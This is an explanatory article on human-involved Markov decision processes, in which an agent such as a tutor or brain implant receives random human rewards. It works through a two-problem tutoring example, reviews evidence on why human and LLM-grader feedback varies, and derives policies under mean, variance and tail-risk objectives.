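# Human-involved Markov decision processes with stochastic human rewards

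## The model and its parts

A human-involved Markov decision process (HMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent, such as a tutoring program or a medical implant, that acts step by step while a person rewards it. In the model, the person is part of the agent's environment and each of their rewards is a random draw, so the same action in the same situation can earn a high reward one time and a low one the next. The name comes from *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which addresses how to predict the way patients or students would rate behavior that nobody has yet tried on them.

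The HMDP is a small extension of the Markov decision process (MDP), which originated in operations research in the 1950s. The MDP is now the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns behaviour from rewards. Nearly all of the HMDP's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning.

### The ordinary Markov decision process

Time runs in discrete steps. At step t the agent observes a state s_t, a description of the current situation, and takes an action a_t. The environment responds with a numerical reward r_t and a new state. The steps need not all last the same length of time. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto allow any successive stages of decision making to count as steps. Their examples of states range from raw sensor readings to having just been surprised.

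The transition probability P(s'|s,a) is the chance that the next state is s' after action a in state s. It depends only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property that gives the model its name. Sutton and Barto read this property as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Suppose five easy problems in a row bore a student, and the boredom affects how they handle the sixth. The model is then correct only if the state includes the boredom or the five problems.

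A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) also includes the rewards in the trajectory, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) leaves them out. The narrower definition is handier when nobody sees the rewards.

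The return adds up the rewards of an episode of T steps:

G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … + γ^(T−1) r_(T−1)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting is used partly because an endless stream of rewards of 1 has an infinite sum, whereas the discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. If every episode ends, the undiscounted sum is finite, so γ = 1 can be used.

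The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the expected return for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action value, Q^π(s,a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. Since value is an average of the returns from all possible episodes, and each return is the result of a single episode, a tutor whose policy has a high value may still leave many students with a bad session.

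Many treatments write the reward as a fixed number R(s,a), but the theory also allows random rewards, so these are not new in the HMDP. Sutton and Barto define the environment by a joint probability p(s',r|s,a) of next state and reward, so their rewards are random from the outset. Agarwal and colleagues work mostly with fixed rewards but note that the reward could be a random variable whose distribution depends on s and a, an extension they describe as often straightforward.

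### Two rewards instead of one

Gao and colleagues write the HMDP as a tuple with seven entries:

M = (S, A, P, R, R^H, s0, γ)

As before, S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P the transition distribution and γ the discount factor. The paper's notation defines P as a map from state-action pairs to states, which would make the next state certain, but P is meant to give the transition probabilities. The initial state s0 is drawn from a starting distribution. The remaining parts of the model are its two rewards.

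R(s,a) is the environmental reward, which designers compute from the state and action using a formula they wrote, usually to train the agent. The name is slightly confusing, since the person is also part of the environment. Gao and colleagues studied a tutoring system in a university course on probability and statistics. Its reward is +1 when the student's answer to the current problem is at least 80% correct, and 0 when the answer is below 80% or the tutor displays the full solution. A student who solves the problem with hints earns the same +1 as one who solves it alone.

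The human reward distribution R^H(r|s,a) gives the probability of each human reward r after action a in state s. A draw from it at a single step is an immediate human reward (IHR). Gao and colleagues model this reward as random because many underlying factors may affect people's feedback.

Treating the person as part of the environment follows an old convention. Sutton and Barto assign to the environment anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily, and they always treat the reward computation as external to the agent, even when it happens inside the agent's own body. A tutor can influence how a student reacts but cannot set the reaction arbitrarily, so the student is part of the environment.

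Without R, the tuple is an ordinary MDP with random rewards, and the standard theory applies unchanged. R is included because designers can compute it whenever they like and have normally trained the agent on it, whereas the human reward is what they want to know about. The definition does not require the two rewards to be related, so they may be closely correlated or independent. It also does not specify which one the agent should maximise, so the user must choose an objective, which an ordinary MDP already includes. Gao and colleagues choose the human reward, and they use it to evaluate policies, not to train them.

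"Human reward" also covers more than the phrase suggests. In one of their applications, a brain implant for Parkinson's disease, half of the final score is a satisfaction rating from 1 to 10 that the patient gives. A quarter is the speed of the patient's hand grasp in a motor test, and the last quarter is the amount of tremor that a wearable sensor picks up. In the tutoring application nobody's opinion enters at all. The score there is a gain between two exams, with grades on a scale from 0 to 1:

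(score after − score before) / √(1 − score before)

The human reward is a reward that comes from a person, whether the person states it or someone measures it. A noisy rating and a noisy exam result are both written R^H, though they may need quite different explanations.

Either way, the score is direct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is used to train many language models, people most commonly say which of two trajectories they prefer, as Kaufmann and colleagues describe. Gao and colleagues point out that patients often cannot make such comparisons, since they may not undergo the same surgery several times and then rank the experiences.

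### A tutor with two choices

A small example shows how the parts fit together. A tutoring program takes a student through two problems. For each problem, it either gives a hint or shows the solution. A hint may help a lot or not at all, so it earns a human reward of 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Showing the solution always earns 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | states | first problem, second problem, session over |
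| A | actions | hint, solution |
| P | transition probabilities | either choice leads on to the next state with certainty |
| R | environmental reward | any formula the designers choose |
| R^H | human reward distribution | hint: 2 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0; solution: always 1 |
| s0 | initial state | first problem |
| γ | discount factor | 1 |

The mean reward of a hint is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.6 × 2² − 1.2² = 0.96. The reward of a solution has mean 1 and variance 0. Gao and colleagues require γ to be strictly below 1, but this session always ends after two steps, so we can use γ = 1 to simplify the arithmetic.

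Suppose the tutor gives a hint first and a solution second. The human return is then 3 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, so its mean is 2.2. A tutor that flips a fair coin at each problem also has a value of 2.2, since the average reward per step is (1.2 + 1)/2 = 1.1.

### What the designers get to see

The definition of the model is only half of what Gao and colleagues set out. The other half is an assumption about observation. The designers know R and can compute it for any state and action. They do not know R^H, and they never observe an immediate human reward. At the end of each episode they receive one number, the human return:

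G^H = r^H_0 + γ r^H_1 + … + γ^(T−1) r^H_(T−1)

(The paper's own statement of the assumption runs the sum to T, but its estimators stop at T − 1, which is the index of the last action.)

In the example, the designers might receive a record of "hint, hint" with a final score of 2. One hint worked and the other did not, but the record doesn't show which. Real episodes are much longer. A session in the tutoring application has 12 problems, and a session with the brain implant has at least 300 steps of two seconds each. Each session gets a single score at the end.

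Gao and colleagues assume that the designers neither know the distribution R^H nor see draws from it. These limitations are separate, because designers who knew R^H could work out the best policy without seeing any draws, while designers who saw every draw might still have to estimate R^H.

Gao and colleagues use a single score at the end of each episode partly because outcomes are often unclear before then. Doctors often cannot tell how a therapy has turned out until the treatment cycle is complete, and a student's progress over a semester shows up mostly in the final grade. They also chose a single score because they consider it the harder case, and they say their set-up extends to occasional feedback during an episode.

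Much of the older work on human feedback instead assumed that a trainer watches the agent and reacts as it goes. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) covers methods that use this feedback itself as the reward, treating it as an instantaneous rating of the agent's current decision. In a 2011 method by Pilarski and colleagues, for instance, silence from the trainer counts as a reward of 0. The difficulty in these methods is interpreting each reaction, whereas with one score per episode, the designers must first work out which steps deserve the credit.

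The formula for G^H also assumes that the final score is a sum of step rewards. A patient who gives a session 7 out of 10 has presumably not added up 300 step rewards, and may have judged the session by its worst minute or its last. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on human evaluation of AI behaviour, avoids the assumption by assigning the human's return directly to the whole trajectory. Its formal set-up therefore covers preferences that no sum of step rewards can express, but there may be no step rewards to recover.

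### What the notation implies

The distribution R^H(r|s,a) conditions the human reward only on the state and the action. This is a strong claim, because it means that nothing else affects the human reward once the state and action are given.

Each human reward is a fresh draw from a distribution that depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier steps or the person's identity. In the model, a student who has just received a useless hint is as likely to welcome the next one as a student in the same state whose first hint helped.

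If the tutor in the example gives two hints in a row and the draws are independent, the human return is 4 with probability 0.36, 2 with probability 0.48 and 0 with probability 0.16. Its mean is 2.4 and its variance is 1.92. Suppose instead that 60% of students like hints and always reward them with 2, while the other 40% get nothing from them and always give 0. The reward at any single step has the same distribution as before, with a 0.6 probability of 2, but the return is now 4 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The mean is still 2.4, but the variance doubles to 3.84. Wrongly assuming independence therefore doesn't change the tutor's average score, but it underestimates the share of students who leave with nothing, giving 16% instead of 40%.

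A proof in the appendix by Gao and colleagues, about the variance of their estimates, also relies on this independence. One line splits the expected product of human rewards from two different steps into separate expectations. This is valid only if the earlier reward carries no information about what comes later, given the trajectory so far. In the example, the expected product of two hint rewards is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 if the draws are independent. The split fails with the two kinds of student, because the expected product is then 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

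The same line of the proof also needs the environment to draw the next state and the human reward separately. The tuple leaves this implicit, though it is the natural reading because P and R^H are separate entries. In practice the two draws may well be correlated, since a student who solves the problem thanks to a hint will probably be more pleased with the hint than one who stays stuck. Sutton and Barto's joint probability p(s',r|s,a) can represent this correlation.

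The agent's policy is not on the list either. It affects the human return by determining which states and actions come up, but it does not affect the reaction to any one of them. Some researchers who model human feedback disagree. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a method called COACH, which treats feedback as a measure of the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the agent's current policy would achieve on average. Under that interpretation, a person may praise a hint from a tutor that usually blurts out the answer but react with indifference to the same hint from a tutor that usually does better.

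A standard remedy for some of these problems is to add information to the state. If the state records whether the student likes hints, a hint always earns 2 from a student who likes them and 0 from one who doesn't, so the reward is no longer random. How random the human reward looks therefore depends partly on how much the state includes. Anything that affects the person's reward but is missing from the modelled state is hidden context, and designers can add it to the state only if they can observe it.

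When part of a person's state cannot be observed, designers can still model it as hidden. *HOPE* (Gao, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the paper that named the HMDP, does this for tutoring and sepsis treatment. It models the student or patient as a partially observable process. The agent never sees the true state and acts on observations that give only partial information about it. The immediate reward is a fixed function of the true state and the action. In this model, two students who look identical can react differently because their true states differ, and that difference can persist from one step to the next. The HMDP instead treats the visible state as complete and models the remaining variation as chance, drawn anew at every step.

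## Why the same behaviour receives different feedback

A student may give a good hint a low rating because their finger slipped or because they dislike hints. A slip does not affect the next rating, while a dislike of hints lowers every rating that student gives. Both widen the human reward distribution R^H(r|s,a), but only the slip fits the HMDP's assumption that each human reward is drawn independently.

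### Variance within and between contexts

Let z stand for the hidden context, such as the person's identity, mood or beliefs. A standard identity in probability, the law of total variance, splits the variance of the human reward into two terms:

Var(r|s,a) = E[Var(r|s,a,z)] + Var(E[r|s,a,z])

The first term is the average variance within a context, which is how much one student's reward would vary if they received the same hint repeatedly in the same mood. The second term is the variance between contexts, or how much the average reward differs across students and moods.

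In the tutoring example, the reward of a hint has a variance of 0.96. If every hint succeeds or fails by chance, all of that variance is within contexts. If instead one kind of student always gives 2 and the other always gives 0, all of it is between contexts.

The split matters once a session contains more than one hint, because chance errors partly cancel as the rewards add up, while a student's taste pushes every reward in the same direction. Suppose the context stays the same throughout a session with n hints, and the remaining noise is independent. With γ = 1, the variance of the human return is then

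Var(G^H) = n × E[Var(r|s,a,z)] + n² × Var(E[r|s,a,z])

For two hints, the formula gives the earlier variances of 1.92 and 3.84, and the gap widens quickly as the number of hints grows. With twelve hints, the mean return is 14.4 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 3.4 under pure chance and 11.8 with two kinds of student.

Real students probably fall in between. Suppose a hint works 90% of the time for the 60% of students who like hints and 15% of the time for the rest. The overall success rate is still 60%, but the variance now splits into 0.42 within contexts and 0.54 between them. A two-hint return has a variance of 2 × 0.42 + 4 × 0.54 = 3.00.

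How long a context lasts matters more than whether designers can see it. If a student's mood changed completely at random between hints, it would be hidden context, but it would behave exactly like independent noise, and the HMDP would describe it correctly. That description fails when the context persists across steps, and the context can then even change which policy is best. It also fails when the context is linked to the choice of action. If past tutors gave hints mainly to students who asked for them, the recorded ratings overstate how much other students would like a hint.

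Researchers treated human variation as chance long before the HMDP. A common model of human choice is the Boltzmann distribution, in which a person picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times its reward. Under this model, people choose better options more often, and their mistakes are random. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that such models are too simple because feedback is personal, contextual and dynamic. In the notation above, they want researchers to model z. Their position paper presents no new data, and they concede that more realistic models will probably make learning harder.

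In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) make feedback depend on context, which they formalise as a "feedback state" with one part each for the person, the interface and the agent. The person's part includes what they know and how exhausted they are. Designers usually know which interface and which version of the agent they used and can add both to the modelled state, so most of the context that stays hidden concerns the person.

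### Where the variation comes from

| Cause | In the tutoring example | How long it lasts | How to model it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary inconsistency | a student wavers between two scores and picks one | one rating | independent noise |
| Differences between people | some students like hints, others just want the answer | every session with that person | hidden context |
| Shifting use of the scale | a hint that once earned top marks seems ordinary after many good ones | minutes to months | hidden context that drifts |
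| Delay | a reaction to the first hint arrives during the second problem | a step or more | hidden context, until the state includes earlier steps |
| Fatigue | a tired student marks everything down | the rest of the session | hidden context that drifts |
| Beliefs about the agent | a student who has seen the tutor make a mistake distrusts a correct hint | until the belief changes | hidden context |
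| Facts the state omits | a student solved a similar problem on paper last night | as long as the fact matters | hidden context, until the state includes the fact |

Delay is unusual because the missing information is already in the record. If the reward after the second problem reflects the first hint, designers can fix the model by adding the previous action to the state. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which people's rewards corresponded to both past actions and future rewards. Adding the previous action does not account for rewards based on what a person expects to happen next.

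The state can leave out much of what affects a person's rating. In the brain-implant application of Gao and colleagues, the state consists of the last ten readings of one brain signal, which cover 20 seconds. The patient also feels their own stiffness and tremor, and knows what kind of day they have had. Gao and colleagues similarly note that someone's satisfaction with a diabetes therapy may depend on how active they were that day. A rating that looks random to the designers may therefore have a reason that is clear to the patient.

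### Rating the same clip twice

To measure how much one person's feedback varies, researchers need to show them identical behaviour more than once. Yu and colleagues did this with 90 crowdworkers, who judged a robot arm reaching for and pressing a button. Each worker watched 200 three-second clips, each showing one robot action. Half the workers marked each clip as good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips were exact copies of the first hundred, but nobody told the workers this. Three robotics experts in a pilot study did not notice the repetition.

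The workers who chose between good and bad repeated their own judgement 76.3% of the time. Those who gave scores repeated the exact score only 25.2% of the time, but came within one point 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7%. Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as good/bad judgements if small mismatches are allowed. Even with a generous two-point allowance, scores would match by chance less often than good/bad judgements. Random scores would fall within two points of a worker's earlier score about 40% of the time, whereas random good/bad choices would match 50% of the time.

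These figures also give a rough estimate of the variance within people, which is half the average squared difference between two ratings by the same person. For good/bad ratings coded as 1 and 0, the estimate is 0.237/2, or about 0.12. Ratings coded this way cannot have a variance above 0.25, so inconsistency within workers made up about half of the total variance or more. This is good support for the HMDP's random reward, although some crowdworkers may not have been paying attention.

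Some of this inconsistency was drift over time rather than momentary noise. Between the first and second hundred clips, the average rating of 74 of the 90 workers changed by more than 0.5 points on the 0–10 scale or more than 0.05 on the good/bad scale. Of these workers, 48 became more generous and 26 harsher. The change in ratings was statistically significant for 15 of the 45 workers who rated clips good or bad and 27 of the 45 who gave scores. The clips followed the same order in both halves, so the drift could have come from tiredness, practice or having watched the robot fail.

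The workers also differed from each other. On average, the ratings of a worker who judged clips as good or bad differed significantly from those of 58% of the other workers who did so. Among workers who gave scores, the figure was 84%. It may be higher partly because people use scales differently. Two workers who agree about which clips are better will still give different scores if one of them never goes above 7.

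Some people may also give noisier feedback than others. *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal and Kamal, 2025) reports a study in which ten graduates took a 20-question reasoning test and then judged, in two rounds, whether answers from the language model GPT-4 were correct. Participants who did well on the test repeated 92% of their judgements, while those who did badly repeated 45%, no better than chance. Ten people are too few to estimate the size of this gap precisely. The questions also had right answers, which good reasoners could reach in both rounds, whereas a student rating a hint has no right answer to guide the rating.

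If the pattern holds more widely, the variance Var(r|s,a,z) itself depends on z. Designers who assume the same noise level for everyone would then give erratic raters too much weight and steady raters too little.

### Moving standards and private scales

Ji and Chen (2025) suspected in *Pref-GUIDE* that people raise their standards as an agent learns. An agent that wanders in search of treasure may earn praise for trying early on, but later seem to be failing when it does the same thing. They used existing recordings of 50 people who had each rated agents for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes each in a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. Each rating was a number between −1 and 1 and applied to a clip of three consecutive images and the agent's actions.

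Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to place similar clips near each other on a map, and coloured each clip by its rating. Neighbouring clips often had very different ratings, though the pattern was less clear in bowling. They take this as support for their hypothesis, but the maps show only that ratings were inconsistent, not why. The maps don't show when each rating was given, so random noise would produce the same pattern. Similar clips can also differ in what happened before them. A person who has already watched the agent search a corner will mark it down for going back, but the three images in the clip do not show the earlier visit.

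Ji and Chen's remedy was to turn the ratings into comparisons between clips that the person had rated within the same five seconds, counting differences below 5% of the rating range as ties. Comparing two ratings removes whatever the person's current standard adds to both, but it doubles the variance from independent noise. If all the variation were independent noise, a five-second window would have no advantage over a ten-minute one.

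Reward models trained on these comparisons did better than models trained on the raw ratings, at least when the feedback was high quality. This is consistent with a slow drift in standards, but having many more training examples could also explain it, because every window of ten ratings yields 45 comparisons. Ji and Chen obtained more robust results by taking a vote among models of different people, which should help if part of the variation is specific to individuals.

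People also differ in how finely they grade. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate 100 recordings in one or both of two simulated robot tasks and let them choose how many rating levels to use. The participants used between 4 and 12 levels. The fourth level from the bottom is the best mark on a 4-level scale but a poor one on a 12-level scale, so two people can give the same recording different ratings even if they agree on which recordings are better.

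The participants often gave different ratings to recordings with similar environmental returns. This is not strong evidence of randomness, because recordings with the same return can look quite different. Kharyal and colleagues interpret it as a sign that people care about things the environmental reward does not measure.

Their learning method, R4, uses only the order of a person's ratings, so the distance between levels doesn't matter. Its theory assumes that each person has a fixed reward function and sorts recordings without error, whereas the HMDP assumes the opposite. Yet agents trained on the human ratings did almost as well as agents trained on simulated, error-free ones. Variation may therefore matter less for training an agent than for predicting how somebody will rate a particular session. However, each reward model in this study was trained on one person's ratings, so disagreement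 between people could not harm the training.

Kharyal and colleagues connect changes in people's standards to "response shift", a term from research on patients' quality of life. This problem matters for the brain implant, which Gao and colleagues tested in monthly sessions. A patient who has grown used to milder symptoms may rate a session 7 when they would have rated it 9 a few months earlier.

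### Beliefs about the agent

People sometimes judge an action by what they expect the agent to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Someone who trusts the car will prefer the short road, while someone with the same goal who doesn't trust it will prefer the longer one. In the paper's model, a person scores each action by its advantage under the policy they imagine the agent will follow, so two people with the same reward function can give different feedback if they imagine different policies.

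An experiment tested whether beliefs affect feedback by randomly assigning participants to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of new videos, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one video showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving.

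Participants who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes will have the stronger preference for cautious driving 31 percentage points more often than the other person will.

Because the researchers assigned the videos at random, this is much stronger causal evidence than the studies of drifting ratings. However, neither group differed significantly from the control group, so we can't infer from the study how much ordinary raters' beliefs matter when nobody has manipulated them. Only 146 of the 259 participants passed the attention and quality checks, and the final analysis used 46 per group. It also included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, and the videos may have affected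 which answers those were. The participants compared videos rather than scoring them, although it would be surprising if beliefs affected comparisons but not scores.

In a real deployment, people form these beliefs by watching the agent. A student's rating of the tenth hint may therefore depend on the first nine, so the agent's policy helps create the context for that rating.

### The evidence in the original paper

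Gao and colleagues say they observed the effect of underlying factors on feedback in their own experiments. The appendix they cite for this compares feedback from four patients with beta power, the strength of brain activity in a frequency band that usually runs from 13 to 35 Hz. Parkinson's disease can raise beta power, and the implant's environmental reward penalises high values. The correlations between beta power and hand-grasp speed were low. Those with the amount of tremor and the patients' 1–10 ratings were low to moderate in three patients and strong in one.

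Feedback can correlate weakly with one signal without being random. In the version of the tutoring example with two kinds of student, a student's taste completely determines the reward of a hint. If typing speed is unrelated to taste, its correlation with the reward is zero, even though no student's rating involves chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to patients' individual characteristics and varied symptoms, which are hidden context and would largely persist from one step to the next.

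Direct evidence would require the same patient to rate the same session twice, which is impossible. The closest substitute is to repeat a policy. Gao and colleagues ran each of their final policies for more than ten sessions per patient, but brain states and actions still differed between sessions under the same policy. Their tutoring data cannot separate the causes either, because they include only one gain per student, measured between two exams. A student may have gained little because the tutoring did not suit them or because they had a bad day at the second exam.

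It is still plausible that feedback varies, and the repeated clips used by Yu and colleagues support this claim. But the stronger assumption in the notation, that the variation is drawn afresh at every step, lacks support.

### A study that would separate the causes

The tutoring example shows why repeated ratings from the same student are necessary. If hints succeed purely by chance, a student who meets the same hint twice gives the same reward both times with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If students have fixed tastes, the probability is 1. In the mixed case, where hints work 90% of the time for some students and 15% for the others, it is 0.79. Two different students agree with probability 0.52 in all three cases, so asking more students for one rating each does not help distinguish the cases.

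Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove the same point in *RAR²* for AI systems that grade text as pass or fail. With one verdict per response, the probability of the data depends only on the overall pass rate, so the data contain no information about how consistent the grader is. Two or more verdicts per response make it possible to estimate the grader's consistency. The argument also applies to students if we replace responses with students and verdicts with ratings.

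A better study would ask several people to rate the same recordings at least twice, in sessions on different days, with a new random order for each person and session. Differences between one person's ratings of the same recording would measure that person's inconsistency, and differences between people that persist across days would reveal lasting differences in how they rate. Because the order is random, a steady change in ratings during a session could not come from the recordings getting better or worse. Fatigue should wear off after a rest, while a change in standards may last into the next session.

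The remaining causes need separate experiments. Researchers could test for delay by varying the time between the behaviour and the request for a rating. They could test beliefs as Dandekar and colleagues did, by randomising what people see beforehand. They could test for omitted facts by giving some raters information that others lack, or by looking for recordings that one person consistently rates higher than their general generosity would predict.

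This design works for observers, who can watch a recording twice, but the HMDP is mainly about people who take part in the session. A student who has already solved a problem with a hint cannot repeat the session in the same state. Observers may also remember their first rating and repeat it, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

### Whether AI graders remove the variation

Many developers now use language models to grade the output of other language models. These graders don't get tired, but their scores often change when they grade the same response again. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) took 1,000 prompts with eight responses each and had Qwen3-30B score every response 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10. They measured how well the 16 rounds agreed on the ranking of the eight responses using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

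The median was 0.614, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between two rounds. Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs at least 0.9. Good grading can still produce a low value here, since all eight responses came from the same model and some were probably about equally good. The spread in raw scores is harder to explain this way. For some responses the standard deviation reached about 4.5, which on this scale requires roughly equal numbers of 1s and 10s.

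Yin and colleagues found similar instability in graders that check a response against a list of specific criteria. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal. Averaging several verdicts reduces this noise, because the variance within a response shrinks in proportion to the number of verdicts. They used five verdicts per criterion and dropped criteria for which noise seemed to outweigh real differences between responses. Models trained this way did better than models trained with the same number of verdicts on all the criteria.

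Researchers can also remove the randomness altogether by making the grader always choose its most probable next word. When Yin and colleagues tried this, its verdicts became more consistent, but agreement with human experts was more than 15% lower than when the grader reasoned at length.

The HMDP's assumption of independent draws fits an AI grader better than it fits a person. If the prompt and settings stay the same and each grading starts from scratch, the verdicts are independent draws from one distribution. Hidden context returns when the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers or the choice of grader varies. Keeping these constant removes that variation, but the grader's preferences then affect every score in the same way. In the tutoring example, a grader that always gives a hint a score of 2 has no variance, but 40% of the students may still get nothing from the hint.

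## Choosing a policy when the reward distribution is known

Suppose the designers of the tutoring program know the human reward distribution exactly: a hint earns 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and a solution always earns 1. They only need to decide what the tutor should do. If they want the highest expected human return, they can replace each random reward with its mean and solve an ordinary MDP.

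### Replacing the distribution with its mean

The mean human reward for action a in state s is

r̄(s,a) = Σ_r r × R^H(r|s,a)

The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, even when the terms are correlated. We can therefore treat each step's reward separately. At step t, we first average over the possible human rewards for a given state and action, which gives r̄(s_t,a_t). Then we average over the states and actions that the policy produces:

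E[G^H] = E[r̄(s_0,a_0) + γ r̄(s_1,a_1) + … + γ^(T−1) r̄(s_(T−1),a_(T−1))]

The right-hand side is the value of the same policy in an ordinary MDP whose reward is the fixed number r̄(s,a). Each policy therefore has the same value in both models, so the same policies are optimal in both.

To find that policy, designers can use the Bellman equation, which expresses the best achievable value of a state in terms of the states that may follow it:

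V*(s) = max_a [ r̄(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V*(s') ]

When episodes have a fixed length, we can solve this equation backwards from the end. Once the session is over, the value is 0. At the second problem, a hint is worth 1.2 and a solution 1, so the tutor should give a hint. At the first problem, a hint is worth 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4 and a solution 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. The best policy therefore always gives hints and has a value of 2.4, compared with 2.0 for always showing solutions. If episodes have no fixed end, we can start from any guess at V* and apply the equation's right-hand side repeatedly. With γ below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less.

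This calculation does not use the environmental reward R, which would matter only if the designers wanted to maximise a mixture of the two rewards.

The reduction needs three assumptions. The human return must be a sum of step rewards with finite means. The mean reward at each step must depend only on the current state and action, so that earlier rewards don't help to predict it and the policy doesn't change it. The designers must care only about the expected return. The rewards don't have to be independent across steps. If 60% of students always like hints and 40% never do, a tutor that cannot see the rewards still does best by giving hints, and still averages 2.4.

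The best policy also depends on the spacing of the rewards. If a successful hint earned 1.6 instead of 2, the mean reward for giving hints would be 0.96 and the tutor should show solutions, even though a successful hint would still be the best outcome for a student. A designer who knows only how people rank the outcomes cannot compare the mean rewards.

### When the spread matters as well

With independent draws, 16% of students who get two hints leave with nothing. Some designers would give up part of the average to prevent this. One way to express the preference is a mean-variance objective:

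J = E[G^H] − λ Var(G^H)

The constant λ sets how much average return the designers will give up to reduce the variance.

| Policy | Mean | Variance with independent draws | Variance with fixed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hints | 2.4 | 1.92 | 3.84 |
| One hint, one solution | 2.2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Two solutions | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

With independent draws, two hints are best when λ is below about 0.21, and two solutions are best above it. With fixed tastes, two hints are best only below about 0.07. Between 0.07 and 0.21, one hint and one solution is best, because a second hint would fail for the same students as the first.

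Variance penalises unexpectedly high returns as heavily as unexpectedly low ones. A tail objective avoids this by maximising the conditional value at risk, which is the average return among the worst fraction α of sessions. With α = 0.2 and independent draws, the worst fifth of two-hint sessions includes the 16% that score 0 and another 4% that score 2, so the average is 0.4, whereas two solutions give 2. The certain solution is better whenever α is below 0.8, but at α = 1 the objective is the ordinary mean and hints are again better.

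Both objectives require the whole distribution of the return. Let Z^π(s,a) be the random return after action a in state s if the agent then follows π. The distributional Bellman equation is

Z^π(s,a) =ᴰ r^H + γ Z^π(s',a')

The symbol =ᴰ means that both sides have the same distribution. On the right, r^H is drawn from R^H(·|s,a), s' from the transition distribution and a' from the policy. For a tutor that always gives hints, the equation adds an independent draw for the first problem to the return from the second, which gives the distribution over 4, 2 and 0 worked out earlier.

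This equation requires the independence assumption, which the mean did not. For students with fixed tastes, it would again give the share of worthless sessions as 16%, when the correct figure is 40%. Designers concerned about the worst sessions should therefore also consider hidden context.

Finding the best policy is also harder, because the right action can depend on the rewards so far. With λ = 0.2 and independent draws that the tutor can see, giving two hints scores 2.016 on the mean-variance objective, slightly more than the other two policies in the table. But the tutor can score 2.048 by starting with a hint, then showing the solution if the hint works and giving another hint if it doesn't. This policy requires a state that includes the return so far.

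Whether caution makes sense depends on what causes the spread in rewards. If a hint really does nothing for 40% of students, avoiding it protects those students. But if every hint is worth 1.2 and the zeros and twos are only rating errors, the cautious tutor gives up 0.4 per session without protecting anyone.

### Students whose tastes stay fixed

Suppose again that 60% of students always reward hints with 2 and the rest always reward them with 0, while all students reward solutions with 1. The tutor cannot see a student's type, but now it sees each reward immediately. The problem is partially observable, and the tutor can use the first reward to predict the second.

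The standard solution is to add a belief to the state. Let b be the probability that the student likes hints, given everything the tutor has seen. It starts at 0.6, rises to 1 after a successful hint and falls to 0 after a failed one. A solution leaves it unchanged, since both types react to solutions in the same way. If V₂(b) is the best value at the second problem, then

V₂(b) = max(2b, 1)

V₁(b) = max[ 2b + b V₂(1) + (1 − b) V₂(0), 1 + V₂(b) ]

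The first option in V₁ is to try a hint. It earns 1.2 on average, and the second problem is then worth 2 with a student who likes hints and 1 with a student who doesn't. The total is 1.2 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8. Starting with a solution gives 2.2. The best policy is therefore to try a hint and switch to solutions if it earns 0. This policy earns 0.4 more on average than always giving hints. A tutor that knew every student's type from the start would average 3.2.

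A hint can be worth trying even with a student who will probably dislike it. In a two-problem session, it is worth trying if b, the probability that the student likes hints, exceeds 1/3. In a session of n problems, the threshold is 1/(n + 1). With twelve problems, an 8% chance is enough, since the tutor risks one problem and could benefit on the other eleven.

The gain shrinks when rewards are less informative about the type. In the earlier mixed case, hints work 90% of the time for students who like them and 15% for the rest. By Bayes' rule, one failure lowers b from 0.6 to 0.15 and one success raises it to 0.9. Switching after a failure is still right, but the policy's value is now 2.59. If every draw is independent, a failure gives no information about the next hint. Switching then replaces an expected reward of 1.2 with 1 and lowers the policy's value from 2.4 to 2.32.

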